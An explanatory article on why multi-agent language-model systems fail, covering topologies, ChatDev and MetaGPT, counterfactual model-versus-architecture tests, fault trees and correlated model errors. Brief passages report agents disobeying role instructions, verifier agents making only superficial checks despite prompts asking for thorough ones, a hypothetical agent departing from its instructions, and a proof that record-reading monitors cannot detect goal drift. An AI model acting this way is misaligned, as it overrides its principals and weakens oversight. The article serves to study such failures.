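# Failure analysis of multi-agent language-model systems: model causes and architecture causes

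## How groups of language-model agents work and what counts as a failure

Failure analysis of multi-agent language-model systems is the study of why groups of AI agents get tasks wrong. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next from large amounts of text, which enables it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Since about 2023, developers have built software in which several agents, each running on such a model, take on different roles (planner, programmer, tester) and message one another until they finish a job. When the job goes wrong, the cause may be the model, the instructions for one role, or the way the roles fit together, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the wrong result alone.

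### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls this software scaffolding. It turns the model's output into actions, feeds observations back, and connects the model to tools and memory. For failure analysis, it helps to divide an agent into four parts. The model generates the output. The prompt is the standing text that sets out the agent's role and rules. Memory is whatever record of earlier steps the model receives, and tools are programs the model can call, such as a web search or a code interpreter.

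*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's working cycle with three equations. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which begins as the task description. It picks an action aₜ = π(hₜ), where π is the decision rule that the model supplies. The environment E returns an observation oₜ = E(aₜ), for example the error message from a program that crashed. The software then adds the action and observation to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ), and the cycle repeats. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the software cuts some of the history when it gets too long. An agent can therefore lose an earlier instruction even though the model hasn't changed.

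### From agents to a system

A multi-agent system is several agents that exchange messages or share stored information to complete one task. Kim and colleagues' definition excludes a single agent that drafts an answer and then criticises it, because every decision happens inside one loop. Reid and colleagues also exclude fixed chains of model calls, in which developers have settled every step beforehand. Some of the best-known systems closely resemble such chains. Reid and colleagues note that errors cascade through fixed chains too, so an analyst of failures loses little by including them.

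A system's architecture is everything apart from the model's weights (the numbers set during training), including roles, prompts, message routes, memory, and the rules for checking and stopping. Prompts count as architecture because a developer can rewrite them without changing the model.

Developers use several agents to split up large tasks, explore in parallel and check work. A single agent keeps everything in one history, but a group has to compress what each member has found into messages, and Kim and colleagues point out that this compression loses information. What gets lost depends partly on the topology, the part of the architecture that determines which agents can send messages to which others. Four topologies are common.

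In a pipeline, each agent works on the previous agent's output. A mistake near the start reaches every later agent unless some check stops it.

In a hub-and-spoke system, an orchestrator agent divides the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. The workers generally see only their own parts, so a bad division of the task affects all of them and is hard for them to notice.

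In a peer discussion, all the agents can message one another, usually over several rounds, until they agree. Reid and colleagues consider this arrangement prone to groupthink, in which agents reinforce one another's false statements.

Independent agents work on the same task without communicating, and a final step merges their outputs. Some designs merge them by majority vote. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the final step joins the outputs without comparing them, so one agent's mistake can pass into the result.

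Real systems mix these forms, which differ widely in coordination overhead. Kim and colleagues measured this overhead relative to a single agent: 58% for independent agents, 263% for peers, 285% for an orchestrator with workers, and 515% for a hybrid that adds some peer messages to an orchestrator.

### ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2

Three systems turn up again and again in experiments on failure.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of the same name that simulates a software company working through design, coding and testing. Two agents discuss each subtask, one giving instructions and the other answering. Each phase receives the solution agreed in the previous phase, but not the conversation that produced it.

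*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) also imitates a software company, but as an assembly line of five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. The agents publish documents in a fixed format to a shared pool instead of chatting, and each agent picks out the documents its role needs.

AG2, formerly AutoGen, is a toolkit for building multi-agent systems. Developers choose the agents, how they converse and what ends the conversation (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023, *AutoGen*). Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, ran it in a set-up called MathChat, where a student agent works on a maths problem with an assistant that can execute Python code.

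In systems like these, a single model often plays every role, and only the prompts differ. When Qian and colleagues removed the roles from ChatDev's prompts but kept the same model, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. They used ChatGPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current ones.

A topology does not specify who does each part of the work, who checks it or when to stop. ChatDev's and MetaGPT's developers assign the roles in advance, but an orchestrator can instead assign tasks during the run. A verifier, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, checks work before the system accepts it. Hong and colleagues found that their first versions of MetaGPT overlooked errors during review, so they also had the engineer agent write and run tests, with at most three retries.

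Stopping rules are often crude. ChatDev ends a subtask after two code revisions that change nothing, or after ten rounds of conversation. AutoGen can stop when a message contains an agreed word or when the number of replies reaches a maximum. A bad rule can let a run continue after an agent has given the right answer. Cemri and colleagues reproduce an AG2 run in which the assistant correctly answered that a problem lacked the information to solve it, but the other agent kept sending the same instruction to continue.

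### What counts as a failure

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run in which the system does not achieve the task's intended objective, and they measured failure rates between 41% and 86.7% on seven open-source systems. This definition depends only on the result, so a run in which the agents make repeated mistakes but still deliver a correct program is not a failure. A failure mode is a named, recurring way in which a system goes wrong.

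Applying the definition requires deciding what the objective was, which can be harder than it sounds. Qian and colleagues scored ChatDev's programs on several measures and found that 88% ran, but only 56% were free of placeholder code, meaning stubs left where working code should go. A test that checked only whether a program starts would have passed many unfinished ones. Cemri and colleagues describe a ChatDev chess program that passed the system's review phases but still had bugs during play, because no check compared it with the rules of chess.

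### A failed run, message by message

A simple invented example has three agents, all using the same model. The planner receives the user's request and writes a plan. Its prompt includes an instruction to keep plans to three short steps. The coder turns the plan into a program. The reviewer, which is the verifier in this system, receives the plan and the program, runs the program, and either approves it or sends back comments. The system stops when the reviewer approves the program.

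The user wants a program that reads a file of expenses and prints the total for each month, leaving out any expense labeled "refunded". The file has three lines: $40 on 3 March, $25 on 9 March labeled "refunded", and $10 on 2 April. The correct output is $40 for March and $10 for April.

In message 1, the planner receives the complete request. In message 2, it sends the coder a plan to read the file, group the amounts by month and print each total, but the plan omits the condition about refunds. In message 3, the coder sends the reviewer a program that follows the plan exactly. The reviewer runs the program on a made-up file of ordinary expenses and gets correct totals, but finds that it crashes when the file is empty. The reviewer asks the coder to fix this in message 4, and the coder returns the repaired program in message 5. In message 6, the reviewer approves it, and the system stops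 and delivers the program. The user runs it and gets $65 for March.

The trace of a run is the full, ordered record of its messages, tool calls and outputs. A reader can find the lost condition in this short trace in about a minute. Real traces are far longer, and the 150 that Cemri and colleagues first worked from averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Even the short trace shows only that the condition disappeared between messages 1 and 2, not why.

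Information is sometimes lost between agents in real systems. Cemri and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in charge of a phone service did not tell its supervising agent what format usernames had to take. The supervising agent did not ask, and the logins failed repeatedly until the task failed.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, whether or not it has had any effect yet. An error is a wrong internal state that arises when a fault takes effect. A failure is a wrong result that reaches the user.

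The expenses run has at least two faults. One is whatever made the planner drop the condition, which could be a weakness of the model or the three-step limit in the prompt. The other is the message route, which gives the reviewer the plan but not the original request. The incomplete plan and the program that follows it are errors, and the $65 is the failure.

These labels depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the planner is treated as its own system, it has already failed at message 2, and that failure is an input fault for the coder. This is how an error spreads from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues argue that a language-model agent typically accepts flawed input from another agent as a valid premise, where a human colleague might have questioned it. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) gives an example from MetaGPT, in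 which each role works on the previous role's output, so files end up in the locations set by the architect's early design instead of where the task expects them.

A fault does not always cause a failure. It may stay dormant, as it would for a user with no refunds, who would get correct totals from the same program. Or a check may catch the error before it leaves the system, as the reviewer might well have done if it had been given the request.

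Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev at different points and scored what it had produced. The share of programs that ran rose from 74% after the code-completion phase to 88% after review and testing, so the checks removed errors that would otherwise have reached the user. But over the same two phases, the share of programs without placeholder code fell from 62.5% to 56%, which suggests that the repairs introduced some new errors.

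Cemri and colleagues had a language model label the missteps in runs whose outcome they already knew, and found many in successful runs. In MetaGPT, a third of the successful runs departed from the task's specification, compared with about 17% of the failed ones. Two other missteps, not recognising when to stop and withholding information from another agent, appeared only in failed runs. The percentages are consistent with samples of only ten or twelve successful runs per system, so the exact values deserve little weight, but they are enough to show that a misstep found in a failed run's trace is not necessarily the cause of the failure.

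### Why the source of a failure matters

Someone repairing the expenses system can change the model, rewrite one agent or reorganise the group. If the model tends to drop conditions from requests, a better model may write complete plans, and the other agents can stay as they are. But if the planner dropped the condition to meet the three-step limit, a better model may follow the same limit and drop it again, at greater expense. In that case, the repair is to change one line in the planner's prompt.

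The reviewer never received the request, so using a stronger model or a stricter prompt would not enable it to detect the missing condition. Fixing this requires changing the message route so that the reviewer receives the request. That change would also give the system a chance of catching other omissions by the planner.

More than one of these repairs could have made this run succeed, so the success of one does not prove that it removed the only cause. The trace does not show whether the model or the prompt caused the problem in message 2, because it would be the same in either case. Identifying the cause requires further runs, with a different model in the same architecture or the same model in a different architecture.

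## What separates a model cause from an architectural cause

A developer can try to repair the expenses system by changing the model or the design, and each repair also tests what caused the failure. Applying these tests requires distinguishing the model from the agent, because people often say that "the model" failed when they have only seen an agent fail.

### The model, the agent and the architecture

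The model is only the weights, and the architecture is everything else in the system. An agent includes both, because it runs on the model's weights but its prompt, tools and memory belong to the architecture. A developer who learns that the coder agent failed therefore knows where to look, but not whether the fault is in the weights or the architecture.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write an agent as H[M], a harness H around a model M. "Harness" is another name for scaffolding, and here it also covers retries, stopping, permissions and budgets. A defect in any part of the harness can make an agent fail even when the model is good.

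The harness can greatly change a model's score. Zhang and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2.7 in several harnesses on ClawMark, a benchmark of 100 workflows that each span several days. It averaged 11.9 points out of 100 in the Pi CLI harness and 70.4 in OpenCode. Nearly all the Pi runs ended normally, so crashes don't explain the low score. In 40.5% of them, the model's reasoning announced an action, but the response then contained no action and no visible text. The researchers found no such lapse when the same model ran in OpenCode, though someone reading only the Pi traces would probably blame the model. The lapse also explains little of the low score, since the Pi runs that contained it scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

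Many agent faults are ordinary software faults. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The leading root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the agent relied on (21.9%). The sample consists of closed problem reports and accepted code changes, which favours such faults because a programmer can rarely close a report by improving someone else's model. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of all agent failures that are unrelated to the model.

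### Two counterfactual tests

The model test changes the model and keeps the architecture the same. If the failure goes away, it had a model cause. The architecture test does the reverse to identify architectural causes. Both tests are counterfactual because they compare what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. The tasks, tool access and resource limits have to stay the same so that other differences don't affect the comparison.

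A developer learns more from a change that fixes the failure than from one that doesn't. If one replacement model fails in the same way, another might not. If one redesign doesn't help, the developer may have changed the wrong part. The result also depends on which agents get the new model. In the expenses system, a stronger planner might prevent the failure, but a stronger reviewer would not.

A single successful rerun proves little, because language models usually vary their outputs for the same input. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode succeeded in 62.8% of its attempts at 45 software-repair tasks, but it solved 82.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Many tasks that failed in one attempt therefore succeeded in another with nothing changed. The tests should therefore compare success rates over repeated runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the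 same principle to single steps of a run by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

Success rates can also hide that one failure has replaced another. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which studies agents that use tools, found that changing the harness often changed the type of failure instead of making every type more or less common. To explain a particular failure, a developer has to check whether that failure went away, as well as whether more runs succeeded.

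### When both tests succeed

Suppose a reviewer agent approves a buggy program. The developers rerun the task 100 times in each of four set-ups. Each set-up uses either the current model A or a stronger model B, and the reviewer's reading of the program is either the only check or is combined with a fixed set of human-written tests. The success rates below are invented.

| | Reviewer only reads the program | System also runs the tests |
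|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 65% |

The original system is in the top left. Changing only the model raises success by 30 points, and so does adding only the tests, so the model test and the architecture test both succeed. The failure has both a model cause and an architectural cause, and it makes no sense to ask which is "the" cause.

The interaction effect is the extent to which the effect of an architecture depends on the model, or the reverse. With two models and two architectures, it is the gain from the new architecture under model B minus the gain under model A:

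I = (65 − 60) − (60 − 30) = −25 points.

An interaction of zero would mean that the tests help both models equally. Here it is negative because the two repairs largely substitute for each other. Once either is in place, the other adds only 5 points. For larger grids, Zhang and colleagues calculate a residual for each pairing of model and harness by taking its score, subtracting the model's average and the harness's average, and adding the overall average. They apply this to the rate at which runs finish properly, whether or not the answer is right.

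The interaction also makes it hard to say how much of the failure rate is due to the model. Each change alone gains 30 points, but both together gain only 35. One way to divide the 35 points is the Shapley value, which *Causal Agent Replay* uses for steps that interact. It averages the gain from a change over every order in which the changes could be made. Changing the model gains 30 points if done first and 5 if done second, so the model's share is 17.5 points, and the architecture's share is the same. The shares add up to 35, but they don't predict the result of making only one change, which would gain 30 points.

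Testing a model change and an architecture change separately can miss both causes if the changes have a large positive interaction, meaning they help much more together than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose the reviewer never sees the user's request, and its model is too weak to compare a request with a program. Using a stronger model might raise the success rate from 30% to 32%, and sending the reviewer the request without changing the model might raise it to 31%, while doing both raises it to 70%. A developer who tried one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the model nor the architecture mattered.

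Interactions between model and harness can be large in practice. On the software-repair tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in the harness Codex CLI, but lost by 32.2% to 62.8% in OpenCode. The interaction is about 36 points. DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI is only ten attempts out of 180 and could be chance, but MiniMax's improvement in OpenCode is far too large for that. These tests used single agents, so they provide little evidence about the size of interactions in a team.

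In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged or blocked messages between agents, then tried two repairs on the same failures: adding a message route and changing the model. The extra route fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, and a different model fixed 0.2% to 4.5%. Both repairs worked on less than 5% of the failures that at least one of them fixed. Failures with two causes were therefore rare in this experiment, but the researchers had put the original fault in the message path, which favored the architecture test.

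### Four hard cases

In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Cemri and colleagues classify this kind of disobedience under "system design issues", but they list three possible causes, so the category doesn't identify the cause. The three are the design of the roles and workflow, a poor prompt from the user, and a limitation of the model. The failure has a model cause if another model waits for agreement under the same prompts, and an architectural cause if the same model waits once its prompt says who may end the discussion. The developers could also make the software accept a closing message only from the chief executive, which would make the disobedience harmless whatever its cause.

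Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's prompts so that only senior roles could end a discussion, and its success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, a gain of three programs. They had also given the reviewing agents better instructions, so the role change may not account for the whole gain.

They draw a bolder conclusion from asking ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle. ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed list of words, and did so again after they explicitly ruled out a fixed list. They take this as a sign that the fault lies in how ChatDev is designed to interpret requests. The second attempt makes it unlikely that a vague request was to blame, but a model that follows instructions poorly would have produced the same two programs, so the example alone can't show whether the model or the design is at fault.

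A reviewer that approves a bug is hard to classify for a different reason, because either a better model or a change to the architecture can fix the failure. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. Stricter wording may therefore achieve little. The remaining options are a better model or a program that runs the tests regardless of what the reviewer does. These may catch this bug equally well but differ on others. A stronger reviewer might catch errors that the test writer didn't anticipate, but it could also miss an error that a test would catch every time.

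Missing information has several causes that look alike from outside. Suppose the coder used the wrong date format. Cemri and colleagues point out that another agent may have withheld the correct format, the coder may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it from the conversation history. A developer can narrow down the cause by checking whether the sender had the correct format, whether the sender's message included it, whether the software passed it to the coder's model, and whether the coder's output used it.

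Even this may not settle the cause. If the sender had the format and left it out, a better model might have included it, but a message template with a required field for the format would also have worked. If the software cut the format from the coder's history, a more intelligent model could not have recovered it. But a model with a larger context window might still pass the model test, because the software would no longer need to cut anything. If the format reached the coder and the coder did not follow it, the model seems to be at fault, though the architecture made the task harder if it placed that one line among a hundred pages of other text.

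Messages can also lose content in transit. Among the failures that Zhou and colleagues traced to partly delivered messages, 76.2% gave no immediate sign of a problem. A trace that records what each agent sent, but not what the next one received, would make the receiver appear to have ignored information it never had.

In the last case, every agent does as told and the result is still wrong. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are each safe may be unsafe together, even when one organisation controls them all. For example, an online shop might have one agent that discounts slow-moving products and another that reorders whatever sells quickly. The first cuts the price of a lamp to below cost, the lamp sells out, and the second orders more. Both agents have followed their instructions, but the shop loses money on every lamp. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites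 the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's general point that accidents can happen while every component works as designed.

The cause looks clearly architectural, because an equally obedient replacement model would lose the same money, while a rule that stops the second agent from reordering products sold at a loss would end the problem. A stronger model might notice the loop and refuse to reorder, in which case the model test would also succeed. But the agent would have departed from its instructions to do so, and a shop owner who needs predictable agents may not want that repair.

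### Where prompts and fine-tuning belong

Prompts are part of the architecture. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, changes the weights and so is part of the model. An instruction such as "Wait until the chief executive agrees" is therefore part of the architecture when it is in a prompt, but becomes part of the model once developers have trained that behaviour into the weights.

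Prompts complicate the model test. Developers usually refine a prompt for one model, so a replacement may do badly with it for reasons that a few edits would fix. Keeping the prompt unchanged shows what would happen if someone switched only the model. Rewriting it for each model gives a fairer idea of what each can do in the role, but also changes the architecture. Both experiments are useful if researchers state which one they ran.

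Memory causes a similar problem. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) examines agents that work over several sessions and change models partway through. It compares how the new model performs when given the old model's history and when given its own. Memory is part of the architecture by definition, but here its contents come from the old model, so replacing the weights doesn't remove all of that model's influence. A test that isolates the effect of the model has to start each run with empty memory, or at least with the same memory for both models.

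Fine-tuning a model for one harness makes model and architectural causes even harder to separate. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on the same tasks in several harnesses, then testing the model in harnesses not used in training. If fine-tuning helps only in the harness used for training, the gain is an interaction effect and may vanish in a different harness. If the model then fails in a new harness, either returning to the old harness or installing a model trained for the new one would remove the failure, so both tests would succeed.

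### The objection that the boundary is a convention

If an instruction can move from a prompt into the weights, the boundary between model and architecture may be mostly a matter of convention. A strong enough model could compensate for almost any design. It would fit the refund condition into a three-step plan, ask for a missing date format, and test its programs without being told to. On this view, nearly every failure has a model cause, and "architectural cause" just means a problem that today's models are too weak to overcome.

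Some developers' accounts of their own work support this. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, derives each feature of a harness from something the model can't do on its own, such as remembering new knowledge or working safely with real files. *The Latticework* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Rajasekaran making much the same point and warning that assumptions about what a model can't do can quickly go out of date as models improve.

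The division of labour between model and harness also changes over time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends letting Claude write code that calls tools and filters their results, which moves decisions about the order of work from the harness to the model. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool outputs raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%. By the definitions used here, this is an architectural change because the weights stayed the same, but it presumably works only with a model that can write good code.

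Some evidence also suggests that the model usually matters more than the architecture. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), success rates varied by 16.8 percentage points across twelve models in one harness, but by only 4.9 to 7.2 points when the harness changed and the model stayed the same. These ranges depend heavily on the models and harnesses tested, and Kimi's 58-point difference between two harnesses on ClawMark is evidence for the opposite view. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that three harnesses each had a characteristic pattern of failures that recurred with two different models. These patterns might not hold with a much stronger model, since the study tested only two.

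The objection goes too far in one respect, because no model can use information it has no way to get. Li and colleagues prove a simple result about monitors that read only a system's internal record: if two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, the monitor can't judge both correctly, because identical inputs lead to identical outputs. The reviewer in the expenses system is in much the same position. It receives the same plan and program whether the user wanted refunds left out or included, so even a perfect model couldn't reliably approve the program in one case and reject it in the other unless the architecture let it ask the user.

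A stronger planner would have passed the condition on, so the failure as a whole may still have a model cause. But paying for a stronger reviewer would not fix it, because the reviewer still would not receive the condition.

The best reason to keep the distinction is that developers in practice choose from a short list of models at known prices, so one of a failure's two causes can be much cheaper to remove than the other. Suppose that in the invented table a run with model A costs 10 cents, a run with model B costs 50 cents, and the tests add 2 cents. Adding the tests to model A costs 12 cents a run, or 20 cents per success. Switching to model B without the tests gives the same success rate at about 83 cents per success.

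Using model B together with the tests would cost another 40 cents a run and produce 5 more successes per hundred runs, or $8 for each extra success. That would be worth paying for a payroll system but not for a hobby project. The boundary between model causes and architectural causes is therefore partly a convention, since it depends on which models and designs are available, but which repair works and what it costs are matters of fact. When a better or cheaper model comes out, the developer has to run the tests again.

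## Fault trees and failures that share a cause

Running every combination of model and design many times soon gets expensive. Fault tree analysis, a method from aerospace and nuclear engineering, lets a developer calculate roughly how much each repair would help from an estimate of how often each agent fails. The arithmetic is simple, but the results can be badly wrong when several agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

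### From one failure down to its causes

A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from one particular failure to the faults that could produce it. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Bell Laboratories in 1962. The classic guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), set out the rules for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission two years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

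The failure at the top of the diagram is called the top event. In the expenses system, it could be "the system delivers a program that prints a wrong total". The analyst looks for the immediate causes of that event, then for the immediate causes of those, and stops at faults that need no further breakdown, called basic events. Vesely and colleagues insist on small steps because an analyst who skips one can miss a cause. The immediate cause of a wrong delivery is that the reviewer approved a wrong program. An analyst who jumped from there to "the coder wrote a bug" would miss the runs in which the coder correctly followed an incomplete plan.

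Events are connected by gates: the event above an OR gate occurs if any of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. A coder's bug reaches the user only if the reviewer also misses it, so those two events go under an AND gate. An omission by the planner is enough by itself to cause a failure, because the reviewer never sees the user's request. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, joining the planner's omission and the AND gate.

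The analyst assumes that the coder works normally and so passes on the planner's omission, which follows what Vesely and colleagues call the No Miracles rule. The coder might happen to leave out refunds even though the plan doesn't mention them, but the analyst ignores that possibility.

If P stands for the planner's omission, C for a bug by the coder and R for a miss by the reviewer, the top event is

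T = P + C·R,

where + means "or" and · means "and". The two terms are the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that together produce the failure. They are useful even before anyone has measured a probability. A cut set with only one event marks a place where the system has no protection, so a developer who wants no single fault to cause a failure can see at once that the planner's work needs a check.

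Changing the architecture often changes the shape of the fault tree, while changing the model changes the probabilities of its basic events. Giving the reviewer the user's request would move the planner's omission under an AND gate, so the omission would cause a failure only if the reviewer also missed it. A better model for the planner would make the omission rarer without moving it. Rewriting a prompt is an architectural change, but it may alter only the probabilities.

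### Working upwards from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the parts to the whole system. The analyst lists the parts, the ways each can fail, and what each failure would do to the system. Vesely and colleagues illustrate it with two amplifiers connected in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In 90% of its failures, an amplifier stops conducting, and the other one keeps the system going. A short circuit in either amplifier brings down the system, and the analyst cautiously assumes that the rarer kinds of failure do too. Short circuits and these rarer kinds make up the remaining 10% of failures, so the probability that a single fault brings down the system is 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0002.

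An FMEA of the expenses system would rate the planner's omission as critical. The basic method assesses faults one at a time, so it would rate the coder's bug and the reviewer's miss as harmless. Analysts can extend it to pairs of faults, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

NASA nevertheless relied on FMEA for years. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early risk calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that the agency avoided similar calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

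### The expenses system in numbers

Suppose the planner omits a condition in 5% of runs, the coder writes a bug in 20%, and the reviewer misses 30% of the bugs. These rates are invented. The general rule for an AND gate is

P(C and R) = P(C) × P(R given C).

If the faults are independent, so that one doesn't make the other more or less likely, this is just the product of the two separate rates, 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. For the OR gate, the easiest route is to calculate the probability that neither cut set occurs and subtract it from 1:

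P(T) = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.06) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.107.

The system fails in about 10.7% of runs. Adding the probabilities of the two cut sets gives 11%. Vesely and colleagues recommend this shortcut for rare events because it slightly overestimates the probability of failure.

Importance measures rank the causes. In the simplest version, a cut set's importance is its share of the total, which is 45% (0.05/0.11) for the planner's omission and 55% for the bug that the reviewer misses. An event's importance is the combined share of all the cut sets that contain it. The coder's bug and the reviewer's miss therefore both score 55%, and the event scores add up to more than 100% because preventing either of these two events would prevent the same failures. A developer using these scores would start with the coder or the reviewer.

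### When the coder and the reviewer share a misconception

The developers might have measured the reviewer's 30% miss rate by planting bugs in good programs, but the reviewer may miss a much larger share of the bugs that the coder writes. For example, if both agents run on a model that wrongly assumes a certain bank's dates put the day before the month, the coder will build that mistake into the program and the reviewer will see nothing wrong with it.

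This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail at once. One of the examples that Vesely and colleagues give is an operator who miscalibrates all the sensors in a plant. Let M be the shared misconception, C′ the coder's other bugs and R′ the reviewer's ordinary misses. The coder writes a bug if M or C′ occurs, and the reviewer misses it if M or R′ occurs. Boolean algebra simplifies the combination:

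(M + C′)·(M + R′) = M + C′·R′.

The misconception is now a cut set by itself, because the reviewer that follows the coder won't catch this kind of bug.

Suppose half the coder's bugs come from the misconception, and the reviewer misses all of those and 30% of the others. Bugs then get through in 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.13 of runs, and the system's failure rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.174. The reviewer misses 65% of the coder's bugs, more than twice its miss rate on the planted bugs.

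| Minimal cut set | Independent faults | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Planner omits a condition | 0.05 (45%) | 0.05 (28%) |
| Coder and reviewer share a misconception | – | 0.10 (56%) |
| Coder writes another bug and reviewer misses it | 0.06 (55%) | 0.03 (17%) |

The percentages are the importance of each cut set. Making the reviewer better at catching ordinary bugs would now help little, because the system would still fail in 14.5% of runs even if the reviewer caught all of them.

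The developers could give all three agents a better model that halves each agent's error rate. Half of the coder's remaining bugs would still come from a shared misconception, so the failure rate would be 1 − 0.975 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.15) = 0.081. Or they could keep the current model and add a test run that independently catches 80% of the bugs left after review, which would give a failure rate of 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.13 × 0.20) = 0.075.

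| | No repair | Better model | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 0.107 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| Shared misconception | 0.174 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

A developer who assumed independence would buy the better model. With the shared misconception, however, the test run is slightly more effective and probably much cheaper. On these numbers, it is more effective when more than about 39% of the coder's bugs come from the misconception. That advantage disappears if the tests catch 75% of the remaining bugs instead of 80%.

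Vesely and colleagues warn that calculations that assume failures are independent can greatly understate how often a system fails, and that the results may only be useful for comparing designs. In this example, assuming independence makes even the comparison wrong.

Switching only the reviewer to a different model is a smaller change that also helps. Suppose the new model is no better overall but doesn't share the misconception, so it misses 30% of all the coder's bugs. The failure rate then returns to 0.107. The misconception is in the weights, but it causes so many failures because the same weights write and check the program. Either a model change or an architectural change can therefore reduce the harm.

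To find such weaknesses, Vesely and colleagues suggest labelling every part with anything it might share with others, such as its manufacturer, location or exposure to dirt. The analyst then picks out the cut sets whose parts all have the same label. For agents, the labels could include the underlying model, a reused prompt or a document that several agents read. This would immediately pick out the coder and the reviewer. Working out which of these cut sets matter takes much longer.

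### Evidence that language models make the same mistakes

The "half" in the example is invented, but researchers have found that real models' errors overlap a lot. The simplest case is one model answering the same question several times. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports intra-class correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for such samples. A correlation of 1 would mean that every attempt at a given question turns out the same way, and 0 would mean that attempts at the same question are no more alike than attempts at different questions.

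The same paper gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At a correlation ρ of 0.53, 13 samples are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the variance of the vote, which stops shrinking as agents are added if their errors remain correlated. Each new sample comes from the same set of likely answers, so if the most likely answer is wrong, more samples make it more certain to win. Voting works better on problems where the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win with less than half the votes.

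Different models' errors also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In data from HELM, a large collection of benchmark results, two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. With agreement that high, an unstated connection seems quite possible. It is more worrying that more accurate models generally made more similar errors. Upgrading every agent may therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder for other agents to catch.

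The models in *Correlated Errors* (2025) are now old, but newer studies have found similar results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that shared family was the main source of correlation among models that answer questions about images. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models with independent errors would score 95% by majority vote even if each were right only 70% of the time, so the shared errors probably lowered the vote's accuracy, unless many of the models were less than 70% accurate.

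*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and all 37 failed on 160 of them. Each of these 160 questions had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among those at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On one question, all 37 models picked the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. Near-unanimity may also mean that the answer key is wrong, which makes these seven questions weaker evidence of shared errors.

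Mixed teams can still be useful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that models trained on overlapping data can't be fully independent, but reports that committees of different models made errors that were weakly correlated enough for voting to help. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites a case in which voting only marginally helped a mixed group of models judge the tone of financial texts. The benefit of a mixed team therefore has to be measured for each task.

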